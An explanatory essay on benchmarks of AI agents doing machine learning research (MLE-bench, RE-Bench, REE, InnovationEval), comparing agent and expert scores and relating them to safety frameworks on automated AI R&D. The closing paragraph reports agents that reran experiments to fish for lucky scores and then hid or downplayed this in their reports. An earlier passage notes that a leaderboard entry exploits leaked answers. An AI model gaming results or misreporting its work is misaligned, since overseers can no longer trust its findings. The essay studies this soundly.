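Several AI companies have safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the safeguards they will add if they find any. Chan and colleagues name three that a benchmark like MLE-bench could inform. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked model autonomy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tracked autonomous capabilities, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly tracked machine learning research and development.

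An agent that can improve any training script could improve the one that trains its successor. Chan and colleagues think such agents could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do. If that happened faster than people could understand the results, developers might build a model capable of catastrophic harm before they knew how to secure or control it. Chan and colleagues also mention that the same ability could speed up medicine, climate science and safety research.

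How well a score reflects real research ability matters much more once companies treat a high score as a warning sign. Chan and colleagues made the rough prediction that a model that solves a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. By 2026 there was evidence to test this prediction.

### Comparing agents with people

Each Kaggle competition has a leaderboard, so an agent's score can be compared with those of the people who entered. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those run by members of the site, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. They estimated that, excluding training time, an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for the other 15. The agent gets the description and the data but no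 starter code, and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU).

The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams compete. Bronze requires finishing in the top 32 of 80 teams, or the top 200 of 2,000. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions, so almost no human could achieve a perfect score.

The comparison between agents and people is unfair in both directions. People often had weeks or months for a competition, but agents can use techniques invented after the older competitions closed. Kaggle also often keeps the test answers secret. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data and compared the agent's score on it with human scores on the original.

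The best agent of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts at each competition and only the best one counting, the figure doubled to 34.1%. For a competition where c out of n runs won a medal, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs did so is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent wins a medal in 2 of 16 runs, that competition counts as 12.5% in the single-attempt average and 76.7% in the eight-attempt average. The second figure applies to a user who can tell which attempt is best, which is often the hard part of research.

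Agents also made poor use of their hardware. GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU (9.1%) as with one (8.7%). Chan and colleagues also gave it two GPUs, and found no attempt to use the second in the several logs they read.

For RE-Bench, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited people to do the same tasks as the agents. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program that runs on a GPU. As in most MLAgentBench tasks, each attempt starts from an existing solution. That solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. The experts usually made progress, scoring above 0 in 82% of attempts, but they matched or beat the reference in only 24%.

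The winner depended on the time allowed:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, and one wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did. But the agents' scores improved less than the experts' with more time. Because MLAgentBench limits the number of actions and sets a low threshold for success, it mostly measures early progress, where agents compare best with people. Its 2023 tests would have needed human scores for comparison, and probably a longer time limit, to provide any evidence about whether agents could replace an engineer.

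### Engineering or research?

Critics often object that MLAgentBench tests engineering more than research. In the CIFAR-10 run printed in the paper, the successful edit widened two layers of a network, a technique taught in introductory courses. Huang and colleagues largely accept this objection, since they call the work machine learning engineering themselves. The objection is weaker for CLRS and BabyLM, the two tasks from current research.

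MLE-bench is open to the same objection. Chan and colleagues point out that its competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a fixed metric, while in real AI research, working out the data and the metric is part of the problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* extends this criticism to all benchmarks of this kind, which show agents making progress on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

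MLRC-Bench was an attempt to test for new methods while keeping an objective score. It consists of seven problems from machine learning research competitions for which no standard solution existed, and its designers measured how much of the distance between the baseline and the top human entry an agent covered:

(agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline)

The best agent, the Gemini model running in ResearchAgent, closed 9.3% of the gap. That result could pass or fail under MLAgentBench's measure, relative improvement over the baseline, because closing the same share of the gap gives a larger relative improvement when the baseline is weaker. If the baseline scores 50 and the top human 80, closing 9.3% of the gap brings the agent to 52.8, a relative improvement of 5.6%, which MLAgentBench would count as a failure. If the baseline scores only 20 and the top human still scores 80, the agent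 reaches 25.6, a relative improvement of 28%, which would easily pass.

The 9.3% is also easier to interpret than a success rate, because the human entries prove that a much better method existed. When every agent fails on BabyLM, by contrast, readers can't tell from the score alone how much improvement was possible.

### How MLE-bench scores rose

MLE-bench's public leaderboard shows how quickly agents improved at machine learning engineering. The table tracks selected entries over 16 months. It lists the original o1-preview agent at 17.1%, slightly above the 16.9% reported in the MLE-bench paper.

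| Date | System | Main model | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models from three companies | 77.8% |

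Better models account for only part of the rise. Famou-Agent gained 16 points in under three months with the same model and the same 24-hour limit, so the gain came from the scaffold. Some of that gain may be specific to these 75 competitions, since they are public and developers can tune a scaffold to them.

Disarray, the top entry, uses leaked test answers, according to its developers. In one competition, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza on an online forum succeed, but a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza, which reveals the outcome. The maintainers' list of known faults includes four competitions that leak answers in similar ways. These are 5.3% of the 75 competitions, so even without any medals from them, Disarray would still have medals in about 72%. That is well above the 61.3% of the best entries without a leakage note, but the notes rely on developers'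 own reports, and the list covers only leaks that someone has found.

A newer result supports this. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reports medals in 70.7% of the competitions after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48. Each figure comes from one run, though the maintainers recommend at least three.

*Pro² Agent* also gives a clue about how the agent wins medals. For the five hardest tasks in one analysis, it counts how many techniques from winning Kaggle solutions the agent rediscovered, and finds that solutions containing more of them tended to score higher. This suggests that much of the skill needed on MLE-bench is finding the right known technique for a problem. Good engineers need this skill too, but it is different from inventing a new technique.

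### Beating experts with known methods

*REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) has the format of a typical MLAgentBench task but sets a much higher bar. An agent gets a working starter solution to a scientific problem and has up to 12 hours to improve it, with the goal of beating the score of an established expert solution run under comparable conditions. The 100 problems come from active research in 23 domains across five scientific areas, so REE tests scientific research in general and provides little evidence about AI research specifically.

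Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. On average, both passed the experts within the first two hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) adds the results for the other two agents, 67 for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7, and reports that Claude won by more than five points on 72 problems. The final score was based on hidden test cases, to guard against agents that only fit the data they can see. Each agent ran once per problem, so chance could easily explain the five-problem difference between the top two, though not their lead over the experts.

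In 2023, agents often failed to improve a simple script by 10%. The best agents of 2026, given a similar starting point, usually beat a specialist's solution. They would presumably meet MLAgentBench's 10% threshold on most of its 13 tasks, though REE can't show this directly.

Xuan also reports that the agents' best solutions mostly adapt or combine established methods. A published expert solution may never have been tuned for 12 hours against one particular score, so an agent can improve on it a lot without a new idea.

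### Looking for a new method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, designed InnovationEval as a test in which known methods would not be enough. The agent must invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model after its main training, and use it to beat a strong existing baseline. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

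The point of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two agents in the main test, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to do all the research, from coming up with ideas to writing code and analyzing the results.

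Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods from memory, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

Despite the gap in scores, the agents did much the same thing on REE and InnovationEval, which was to adapt known methods. That is usually enough to win on REE, because the target is an established solution and any way of beating it counts. On InnovationEval, the baseline already includes much of what established methods can offer, and the target is a gain that took a new idea. The scores also measure different things. REE's 86% is the share of problems won, by any margin, while InnovationEval's 15% is a share of one particular improvement.

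The contrast is also harder to interpret because the tests used different models and InnovationEval has only one task so far, which may be unusually hard. SDPO may have been a larger advance than a typical machine learning paper contains, and agents might match more of the typical advances. Owen and Bye stress how fast progress has been, and think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

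Newer models still fell short of the SDPO paper's result even though their training data probably included the paper, so missing ideas were not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation that it did not credit to SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. This complicates the complaint that MLAgentBench tests only engineering, because the agents' failure to get a known idea to work as well as its inventors had was largely an engineering failure.

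This failure also counts against the 2024 prediction about MLE-bench, because older models had already won medals in well over half of that benchmark's competitions before newer ones failed here. The prediction was only that such models could do "many" open-ended tasks, so a single failure doesn't refute it. But a high medal rate doesn't guarantee the ability that the safety frameworks focus on most.

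Other results from November 2026 also fall between the two extremes. OpenAI said that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), all five models tested fell below the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 machine learning research challenges where agents have 12 hours and must devise their own experiments and metrics.

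InnovationEval also produced a more troubling version of an error from MLAgentBench. In the 2023 CIFAR-10 run, the agent mistook a chance difference between two training runs for the effect of dropout. In 2026, both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't report its reruns at all. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate cheating, but they had to check every result by hand, and a company that used such agents for research would have to do the same.
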